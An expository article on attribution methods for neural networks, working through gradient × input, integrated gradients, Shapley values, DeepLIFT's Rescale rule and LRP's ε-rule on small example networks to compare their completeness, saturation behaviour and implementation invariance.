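# Modified chain rules and simplified rules for propagating attributions through neural networks

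## How is a prediction traced back to its inputs, and where does the gradient mislead?

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for the label "fireboat". Attribution methods divide that output among the inputs, giving each input a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed. Some papers call this number a contribution or a relevance score. People use attributions largely to check models. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions in a chemistry network despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

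Many of the methods that need little computation use the derivative, because the software that trains networks already computes it. A derivative measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. This rate can differ greatly from the input's share of the output, even in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### The chain rule as a sum over paths

A common kind of network alternates linear steps with nonlinearities. In a linear step, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias: z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b. A nonlinearity is then applied to z. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Nonlinearities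 make attribution hard, because without them any stack of linear steps would be equivalent to a single linear step, in which each input's contribution is its weight times its value.

The forward pass runs the network from inputs to output, and the backward pass works from the output back to the inputs. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the backward pass as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, in which the software keeps the numerical derivative of each elementary operation and multiplies these derivatives together without writing out a formula for the whole derivative.

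Along a single chain of operations, derivatives multiply. When one quantity feeds into several later ones, the contributions from each path are added. *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, uses the example z = exp(sin(u²)·log(u²)). With v = u², the exponent is sin v · log v, which depends on v through both the sine and the logarithm. Its derivative with respect to v is therefore the sum of cos v · log v, from the sine, and sin v / v, from the logarithm.

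The same holds for a whole network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative of an output S with respect to an input xi as a sum over every path that connects them:

∂S/∂xi = Σ over paths (product of the weights on the path × product of the slopes f′(z) on the path)

A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from any one input to the output. The backward pass avoids tracing them one by one by summing the contributions that reach each unit before moving to the layer below, so a single pass gives the output's derivative with respect to every input. A ReLU with a negative input has slope 0, so the paths through it add nothing to the derivative. Many attribution rules keep this sum but replace f′(z), the slope of the activation function,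 with another factor.

### Gradient × input, and network A

The derivative alone is a poor measure of an input's contribution. Ancona and colleagues imagine a linear model, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, for the total value of two investments after ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if someone put £1,000 into the first and £10 into the second, the first contributes £1,050 to the total and the second only £100. The derivatives are local attributions, which describe the effect of small changes around the present input, while the amounts £1,050 and £100 are global attributions, which describe the effect of each input as a whole.

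Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input's value, giving xi · ∂S/∂xi. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that this substantially improved heat maps of images. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero.

How good an estimate it is depends on the network. The following one comes from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues. Call it network A:

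f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), the inner ReLUs pass on 3 and 1, the linear step gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 1. All three ReLUs are on, so each has slope 1. Each input has one path to the output, with weight +1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so the gradient is (1, −1) and gradient × input is (3, −1). These scores sum to 2, but the output is 1.

The bias accounts for the gap. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of any ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over all inputs plus the sum of gradient × bias over all biases. In network A, the only bias is −1 and the output's slope with respect to it is 1, so the two sums are 2 and −1, which add up to the output of 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found that it held to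 about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. If a ReLU network has no biases, the second sum is zero and gradient × input adds up to the output exactly. Sarpong and Commey's claim in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that gradient × input adds up only for linear functions is therefore too strong.

The bias term is often large in real networks. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit constants in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using running averages, are often much larger than the explicit biases. A bias belongs to no input, so anyone who wants scores for inputs alone has to decide what to do with its contribution.

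### Baselines and completeness

A contribution must also be measured from a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or, for a text model, a row of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. The papers on DeepLIFT, an attribution method from 2016 and 2017, call it the reference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero baseline. They suggest choosing one deliberately, by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used zeros, the value of the empty background. For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

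An attribution method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the actual input x minus the output at the baseline x′. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums. At the baseline (0, 0), network A's linear step gives −1, which the outer ReLU turns into 0. The output at the actual input is 1, so complete scores must sum to 1 − 0 = 1, but the gradient × input scores sum to 2.

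### Saturation and thresholding

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper gives two small examples in which the gradient misleads more seriously. In the first, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), so the output rises from 0 to 1 as i1 + i2 goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At i1 = i2 = 1 the output is saturated, so both slopes are zero and gradient × input is (0, 0), even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Setting one input to zero at a time also misses their contribution, because the other input alone keeps the output at 1.

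The problem also occurs without ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth curve 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope at x = 1 is 0.034, so gradient × input would also put the contribution of x at 0.034. The sigmoid and tanh functions flatten at large inputs too. Shrikumar and colleagues were concerned about these two functions in their 2016 preprint because the memory gates of recurrent networks use them.

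The second example is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = ReLU(x − 10).

| x | Output | Gradient × input | Gradient × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

Between the first two rows, x grows by 0.2 and the output by 0.1, but the score jumps from 0 to 10.1. The slope switches from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the product applies that slope to all of x, including the first ten units, which only brought the ReLU to its threshold. The inflated 3 in network A is a milder case of the same error.

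The 2017 paper gives mixed evidence on how often these failures occur outside toy examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues erased the pixels that each method ranked as most important for one digit rather than another, and measured how far the network's scores moved towards the other digit. Gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, a method that avoids both failures, and they concluded that the failures are not common on MNIST. But the test depends only on how the pixels are ranked, so it would not detect scores that were all too large by a similar factor. The thresholding problem was visible on simulated DNA, where they planted short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to and compared the strength of each match with its score. Gradient × input rose suddenly once a match reached a certain strength and hardly distinguished between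 stronger ones, so weak matches could get far too much credit.

Those were small networks, but a problem related to saturation also occurs in large language models. In such a model, attention controls how much information each position in a text copies from the others, and the attention weights at a position always sum to one. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider two positions that carry the same information and share the weight equally. Removing either one shifts its weight to the other, so the output changes only when both are removed. They proved that the gradient of an influential attention score nearly vanishes under these conditions, and they found the effect across the models and inputs they tested.

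### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed looks at more than one point. Integrated gradients takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the input has moved:

IGi = (xi − x′i) × average of ∂f/∂xi over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

Adding up slopes along a path recovers the total change in the function, so the attributions are complete, meaning they sum to that change. On network A the path runs through the points (3α, α), and the input to the outer ReLU is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1. The ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the path and on for the second, which makes the average gradient half of (1, −1). Multiplying this by the input (3, 1) gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5), which sum to 1. In the saturated network each input gets 0.5. For the ReLU with bias −10, x's attribution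 equals the unit's output.

Software has to approximate the average from a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough, and they advise users to check the sum, because too few points can give the wrong one. In network A, if we use five evenly spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), three fall in the active half, and the result is (1.8, −0.6), which sums to 1.2. With a single point at the input itself, the result is gradient × input again.

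Integrated gradients can return zero if the whole path from the baseline to the input lies in a flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) calls this a failure, but the output is then the same at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to attribute. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the choice of baseline, which can greatly affect the attributions. For the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute attributions of (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

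Completeness can also conflict with a property of the gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant over whole regions of inputs, and one might want attributions that likewise depend only on which region an input falls in. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no method that scores only the inputs can in general both have this property and be complete. In Network A, for example, if x1 moves from 3 to 5 while x2 stays at 1, the gradient is still (1, −1). But the outer ReLU is now on for three quarters of the path, so the integrated gradient of x2 goes from −0.5 to −0.75.

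### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For a prediction, an input's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that input is switched on, averaged over all possible orders of switching the inputs on one at a time. "Off" can be defined in different ways, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these give very different results. In the version they call Baseline Shapley, an input that is off takes its baseline value.

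The inputs to Network A can be added in two orders. Adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to f(3, 0) = 2, and adding x2 then lowers it to 1, so x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1. Adding x2 first leaves the output at f(0, 1) = 0, and adding x1 then raises it to 1, so x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 0. The average contributions are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

These numbers happen to match the integrated gradients in this example. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns everything to x1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because x1 limits the result, but the result stays at zero unless both inputs increase from the baseline.

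A complete set of scores is also not guaranteed to be useful. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. These methods, which include integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the input. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are still standard baselines for language models. Arora and colleagues tuned both to compare with their own method, which beat them.

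Both ways of repairing the gradient take a lot of computation. Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every point on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation model. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of the inputs, or 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. DeepLIFT was an attempt to overcome saturation and thresholding with a single backward pass.

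## How do modified chain rules replace the derivative?

DeepLIFT keeps the backward pass but replaces the slope at the actual input with a ratio of finite changes. It divides the change in an operation's output from its baseline value by the corresponding change in its input. This ratio can be large even where the slope is zero, because a unit that is flat at the actual input may still have an output far from its baseline value.

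Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules from 2015, shares out each unit's score among the units below it. The best-known LRP rule still amounts to ordinary backpropagation with a different factor in place of the derivative at each nonlinearity, as does DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Let Δx be the difference between a quantity x and its baseline value. For a hidden unit, the baseline value comes from running the network forwards on the baseline input. If C(x→t) is the contribution of Δx to the change in some later unit t, Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier as

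m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. For inputs xi that feed hidden units yj, which in turn feed an output t, the chain rule for multipliers is

m(xi→t) = Σj m(xi→yj) × m(yj→t)

The rule multiplies along each path and adds over paths, so one backward pass can compute it. Since it is a definition, one has to check that the contributions still add up to the change in the output. Suppose that they do so at each separate step, so that the inputs' contributions to each yj sum to Δyj, and the hidden units' contributions to t sum to Δt. Then the total over all inputs is

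Σi Δxi · m(xi→t) = Σj [Σi Δxi · m(xi→yj)] · m(yj→t) = Σj Δyj · m(yj→t) = Δt

The first equality only changes the order of summation. The second uses completeness for the hidden units, and the third uses it for the output. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers a network of any depth.

The proof requires only weak conditions on the rules for individual steps. Even a rule that assigned all of a unit's change to its first input would meet them, so completeness alone does not show that a set of scores is sensible.

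The 2016 preprint describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT that does not treat positive and negative contributions separately. In it, Shrikumar and colleagues derived the same chain rule by assuming that each unit inherits part of the contribution of every unit it feeds, in proportion to how much of that unit's change it accounts for. Computing contributions this way requires dividing by the change in the intermediate unit, which may be close to zero. That division cancels out if the software passes multipliers backwards instead of contributions.

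### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a linear step, y = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, subtracting the baseline values removes the bias and leaves Δy = w1·Δx1 + w2·Δx2 + …. The Linear rule takes each term of this sum as a contribution, so the multiplier of each input is its weight, the same as the derivative. (The 2017 paper also splits these terms by sign, which makes no difference if the Rescale rule handles the nonlinearities.)

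A nonlinearity y = f(z) has only one input, and completeness then leaves no choice. The whole change in y must come from z, which gives the Rescale rule:

m(z→y) = Δy / Δz = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)

Here z0 is the baseline value of z. On a graph of f, the multiplier is the slope of the line joining the baseline point to the actual point, which is the average slope of f between them. For a ReLU, it is the fraction of the interval between z0 and z that lies above zero.

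Network A, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), shows how the two rules work together. The forward passes at the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1) give the following values.

| Step | At the baseline | At the input | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Linear step, z | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 for the first ReLU, −1 for the second |
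| Output, ReLU(z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The backward pass multiplies these factors along each path. For x1 the product is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and for x2 it is 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = −0.5. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5). These sum to 1, the change in the output, whereas the gradient × input attributions of (3, −1) sum to 2.

The only difference from the gradient calculation is the 0.5 at the output unit. The bias of −1 puts z below the threshold at the baseline, so the first half of z's rise from −1 to 1 has no effect on the output. DeepLIFT doesn't give the bias its own score, but the bias still affects the inputs' scores through z0.

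The attributions also match those from integrated gradients, because z changes at a steady rate along the path, so the output unit's average slope equals Δy/Δz. The same is true of any single unit that applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) reached this result in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* by writing a function as a sum of terms such as x1²·x2 and working out how each method divides every term among the inputs. Integrated gradients divides a term in proportion to the exponents, so here x1 gets two thirds and x2 gets one third. Their theorem for the Rescale rule gives the same division, but only within one layer. Across several layers, DeepLIFT multiplies average slopes, and a product of averages can differ from the average of the products.

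### Where the ratio is undefined

The ratio in the Rescale rule is undefined when z equals z0, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. As z approaches z0, the ratio approaches the derivative of f at z0, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead when z is close to z0.

This can affect the scores even when the output has not changed. Suppose the baseline for network A is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0). Both inputs then rise by 1 and their effects on z cancel, so z is 1 at both the baseline and the actual input. A multiplier of 0 for the output ReLU would satisfy completeness, but it would give both inputs a score of 0. The ReLU's gradient at z = 1 is 1, which gives attributions of (1, −1). These also sum to 0, and they show that x1 pushed the output up while x2 pushed it down.

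### What the Rescale rule repairs

The finite ratio fixes both failures that DeepLIFT was meant to overcome. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 as both inputs go from 0 to 1, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5, whereas the gradient gave zero.

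For the thresholded unit y = ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of x = 0, the multiplier at x = 10.1 is 0.1/10.1, or about 0.01, and the contribution of x is 0.1. At x = 12, the multiplier is 2/12 and the contribution is 2. The contribution now rises smoothly with the output instead of jumping to 10.1 at the threshold.

The 2016 preprint also gives an example in which a ReLU affects the network's output by being off. The ReLU outputs 2 at the baseline and 0 at the actual input, and the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero for both inputs, but DeepLIFT attributes one third of the 0.4 fall to the first input and two thirds to the second.

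Completeness can be unhelpful when a network ends in a sigmoid. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x1 + x2 and both baselines are zero. If x1 is 100 and x2 is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x1 gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets only 0.25, although x1 hasn't changed. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore advise explaining the input to the final sigmoid, where x1 contributes 100 in both cases.

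The Rescale rule does not apply to operations with several inputs, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. For max-pooling, the 2016 preprint attributes the whole change in the maximum to whichever value is largest at the actual input. For a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions, the preprint divides the straight line from the baseline to the input into segments according to which function is largest. It then averages the functions' weights in proportion to the segments' lengths.

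The max-pooling and maxout rules can give different attributions for the same operation. If two inputs go from (0, 2) to (3, 1), their maximum rises from 2 to 3. The max-pooling rule gives (1, 0) and the maxout rule gives (1.5, −0.5), both of which sum to 1. By 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues had listed the treatment of maximums as an open question. Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for pooling, as DeepLIFT's public code did at the time. In this example, that gives (3, 0), which is not complete because it sums to 3 instead of 1.

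### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the ε-rule

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to avoid derivatives altogether. Their goal was to explain the function's value at a point, and they argued that the derivative there has no direct relationship to that value.

Their method starts by setting the relevance of the output unit to the output itself, f(x). It then passes relevance down one layer at a time. Suppose that unit j has relevance Rj and that its input is zj = Σi xi·wij + bj. The basic rule gives each unit i in the layer below a share in proportion to its term in this sum:

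R(i←j) = (xi·wij / zj) × Rj

A unit's total relevance Ri is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. Relevance passes through a nonlinearity f unchanged. The shape of f affects the scores only by determining the size of each unit's activation, and so how much relevance the unit receives.

On network A, the output unit has relevance 1 and z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The two inner ReLUs receive relevance 3/1 = 3 and −1/1 = −1. Each has a single input and no bias, so it passes all its relevance to that input. The final scores are therefore (3, −1), the same as gradient × input, and the bias again accounts for the gap between their sum and the output. In general, the shares of unit j's relevance sum to Rj·(1 − bj/zj), and Bach and colleagues describe the rest as absorbed or injected by the bias. They suggest spreading the rest over the inputs if necessary. In network A, an equal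 split would give (2.5, −1.5), which sums to the output, but nothing about the network justifies splitting it equally.

Sarpong and Commey write that LRP conserves relevance by construction and is therefore complete, but for this rule that holds only in networks without biases. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the same qualification in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They point out that an LRP program can therefore be tested by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the scores add up to the output.

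Bach and colleagues were also concerned that the shares can become arbitrarily large when zj is close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small positive constant ε, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

R(i←j) = xi·wij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) × Rj

where sign(zj) is 1 if zj is zero or positive, and −1 if it is negative. The stabiliser absorbs some relevance too. With ε = 0.1, network A's scores shrink from (3, −1) to about (2.64, −0.83), and with a very large ε they all but vanish. LRP with this rule goes by the name ε-LRP.

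### Ordinary backpropagation with a different factor

Ancona and colleagues took the sum over paths that gives the derivative of an output S, replaced each slope f′(z) with a general factor g(z) and left everything else alone:

∂ᵍS/∂xi = Σ over paths (product of the weights on the path × product of the factors g(z) on the path)

They proved that both ε-LRP, with a negligible stabiliser, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule have this form. The methods differ only in the choice of g and in what multiplies the result at the end.

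| Method | Factor g(z) | Final multiplication | g at network A's output unit | Scores on network A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xi | 1 | (3, −1) |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | xi | 1/1 = 1 | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0) | xi − x′i | 1/2 = 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) |

The proof for DeepLIFT is short. Its multiplier for a linear step is the weight, which is also the derivative. Its multiplier for a nonlinearity is the g in the table, and its chain rule has the same form as the ordinary chain rule.

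The result for ε-LRP is less obvious, because the ε-rule divides by zj at every linear step and backpropagation does not. Let Dj be the modified derivative ∂ᵍS/∂xj of the output with respect to unit j's activation. The proof shows by induction, from the output down, that every unit's relevance is its activation times this derivative, Rj = xj·Dj.

The claim holds for the output unit because its relevance is S by definition, its activation is also S, and the derivative of S with respect to itself is 1.

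Now suppose that the claim holds for every unit j in some layer, and take a unit i in the layer below. If ε is small enough to ignore, the ε-rule gives

Ri = Σj (xi·wij / zj) · Rj = Σj (xi·wij / zj) · xj·Dj

The activation xj is f(zj), so xj/zj is f(zj)/zj, which is the factor g(zj). Rearranging gives

Ri = xi · Σj wij · g(zj) · Dj = xi · Di

The last step applies the modified chain rule. For each unit that unit i feeds, the rule multiplies the connecting weight by the factor at the next nonlinearity and by the derivative from there on, then sums these products. The claim therefore holds for the lower layer too, and so on down to the inputs. The denominator zj must include the bias because otherwise xj/zj would not equal f(zj)/zj.

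In effect, the proof moves a division from the linear step, where the ε-rule puts it, to the nonlinearity. This makes the method easier to program, because a programmer only has to override the derivative of the activation function and a deep learning framework can do the rest. It also removes most of the need for a stabiliser, because the relevance of a ReLU or tanh unit shrinks along with zj, so the factor f(z)/z stays bounded. Sarpong and Commey describe the basic rule as numerically unstable near zero, which is true if a program carries out the divisions one layer at a time.

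Arras and colleagues also discuss GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models. Both functions are zero when their input z is zero, so a program can set the factor f(z)/z to zero there without losing any relevance. They prefer this to a stabiliser, whose size is somewhat arbitrary and which can add noise or dampen the scores. For SiLU, defined as z × sigmoid(z), the factor is sigmoid(z), which always lies between 0 and 1.

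This form of ε-LRP is still used. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it in one backward pass, as input × gradient with modified derivatives. It then averages the absolute scores over many samples to estimate how strongly each input affects a forecasting model.

### When the methods give the same scores

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative. These values are also the ReLU's slopes, so ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in any ReLU network, with or without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this in the 2016 preprint by following relevance through two layers. The middle unit's activation cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Deng and colleagues later proved the same result within their own framework.

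The preprint states the result too broadly, for all piecewise linear activations. It holds if each piece lies on a line through the origin, as in a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero. A function that rises from the origin with slope 1 and levels off at a value of 1 is also piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 while f(z)/z is 0.5.

Because of this equivalence, ε-LRP, which was designed to avoid derivatives, gives exactly the same scores as a method based on them, at least in the networks most common in image recognition at the time. It also fails in the same ways. In the saturated network above, the ReLU's activation is 0 at the input (1, 1), so the ReLU receives no relevance, and the output unit's bias absorbs all the relevance.

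Sundararajan and colleagues describe both LRP and DeepLIFT as using "discrete gradients", with steps large enough to avoid flat regions. That is right for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. But the step in LRP's ratio f(z)/z starts at z = 0, where a ReLU bends, so for a ReLU the ratio always equals the slope.

For curved functions, f(z)/z differs from the slope. At z = 2, the slope of tanh is 0.07 and f(z)/z is 0.48, so ε-LRP passes back much more of a saturated tanh unit's score than gradient × input does. With SiLU, the two factors can even have opposite signs. At z = −2, the slope is about −0.09, because the function dips slightly below zero before it flattens out, while f(z)/z is 0.12. ε-LRP is therefore not equivalent to gradient × input in language models that use SiLU or GELU.

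A second equivalence, proved by Ancona and colleagues, holds between ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0. A zero input then produces zero at every unit, so z0 and f(z0) are both zero and the Rescale factor reduces to f(z)/z.

Network A shows why the condition on biases matters. When the bias is −1, ε-LRP gives (3, −1) and DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5). If we remove the bias, the output at (3, 1) becomes 2 and both methods give (3, −1). Gradient × input and integrated gradients also give (3, −1), because in a ReLU network without biases the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

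### Why f(z)/z fails for the sigmoid

If f(0) = 0, then f(z)/z is the average slope of f between 0 and z. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio f(z)/z is not this average slope and grows without limit as z approaches zero. The last column of the table gives the Rescale factor for a baseline value of z0 = 0.

| z | Sigmoid(z) | True slope | f(z)/z | Rescale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.25 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
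| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.199 | 0.099 |

At z = 0.01 the factor is about 200 times the true slope. At z = −0.01 it is about as large but negative, even though the sigmoid's slope is positive everywhere and the two inputs differ by only 0.02.

Suppose that two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99 to z, so that z = 0.01, and that the network's output is the sigmoid of z, 0.5025. With no stabiliser, LRP divides this output in proportion to 1 and −0.99, which gives scores of 50.25 and −49.75. These scores sum to the output, but nearly all of that output would be there even if both contributions were zero, since a sigmoid gives 0.5 when its input is zero. The Rescale rule divides only the change of 0.0025 from that 0.5, which gives scores of 0.25 and −0.2475.

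A stabiliser reduces the problem but doesn't remove its cause. With ε = 0.01, the factor at z = 0.01 falls to about 25, which is still 100 times the slope, and its size now depends mainly on the arbitrary choice of ε.

Ancona and colleagues also found the problem in trained networks. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST, each with four different activation functions, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of removing pixels. They drew 100 random sets of a given number of pixels from each of about a thousand images, set the pixels in each set to zero, and measured how well the sum of those pixels' attributions correlated with the change in the output. ε-LRP failed this test with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is about 0.69 at zero, and its scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that the very large factors near z =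 0 caused this, which fits the arithmetic above, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Bach and colleagues justified their rule only for functions that are zero at zero, such as tanh and the ReLU, so these failures fall outside the conditions they gave. DeepLIFT doesn't restrict the activation function in this way, because it subtracts f(z0), whatever its value. But it requires each nonlinearity to have a single input, and Ancona and colleagues found that it loses completeness in networks that multiply two activations together.

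## What is gained and lost by leaving the ordinary chain rule?

An ordinary derivative depends only on the function that a network computes, so backpropagation gives the same gradient for two networks that build the same function from different layers and constants. DeepLIFT's multipliers come from the values of hidden units, so they can differ between two such networks. Sundararajan and colleagues made this their main objection to DeepLIFT and LRP when they proposed integrated gradients.

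### Implementation invariance and network B

Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs agree for every input. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives equivalent networks the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for this property because attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not mention hidden units. They also point out that, in practice, a network may have more parameters than its function needs, so training can reach different parameter values that compute the same function, depending on the random starting values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that attributions without this property may carry information about the network's architecture.

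Their counterexample pairs network A, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with a second network. Call it network B:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Network B subtracts 1 before the first ReLU instead of after it. If x1 is at least 1, this makes no difference. If x1 is below 1, the input to the output ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function, but the Rescale rule gives different multipliers for network B. With the same baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1) as before, these multipliers are as follows.

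| Step | At the baseline | At the input | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Linear step, z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 for the first ReLU, −1 for the second |
| Output, ReLU(z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

The attribution of x1 is 3 × 2/3 = 2 and that of x2 is −1. On network A the same rule gave (1.5, −0.5). Both pairs sum to 1, so a completeness check would not detect the difference. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) on both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the function that both networks compute.

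A and B are two parameter settings of a single architecture, so they illustrate the practical worry about training. Suppose the first ReLU has a bias of −t and the output unit has a bias of −(1 − t). Every t from 0 to 1 gives the same function, with A at one end and B at the other. Rescale assigns (3 − t)/(2 − t) to x1 and −1/(2 − t) to x2, so the score of x1 rises from 1.5 to 2 as t increases. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for every t.

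Rescale scores stay the same under other changes that preserve a ReLU network's function, such as reordering the hidden units, or doubling a ReLU's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights. Sundararajan and colleagues give only their constructed pair of networks, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between trained networks.

### Why finite slopes fail to combine

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which they say does not hold in general for "discrete gradients", meaning slopes over finite steps. With g as the input of a system, h as an intermediate quantity and f as the output, they write, for an actual input x and a baseline x′:

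(f(x) − f(x′)) / (g(x) − g(x′)) ≠ (f(x) − f(x′)) / (h(x) − h(x′)) × (h(x) − h(x′)) / (g(x) − g(x′))

If f, g and h are single numbers, this is wrong. The factor h(x) − h(x′) cancels on the right, so the two sides are equal whenever the denominators are not zero. For example, let h = ReLU(g − 1) and f = h². As g goes from 0 to 3, h goes from 0 to 2 and f from 0 to 4. The slopes are 2/3 and 2, and their product is the overall slope, 4/3.

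Completeness extends this to networks with many paths. If only one input differs from its baseline value, the Rescale rule gives every other input zero, so the changed input must receive the whole change in the output, however the layers are arranged. Rescale scores can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function only if at least two inputs have changed.

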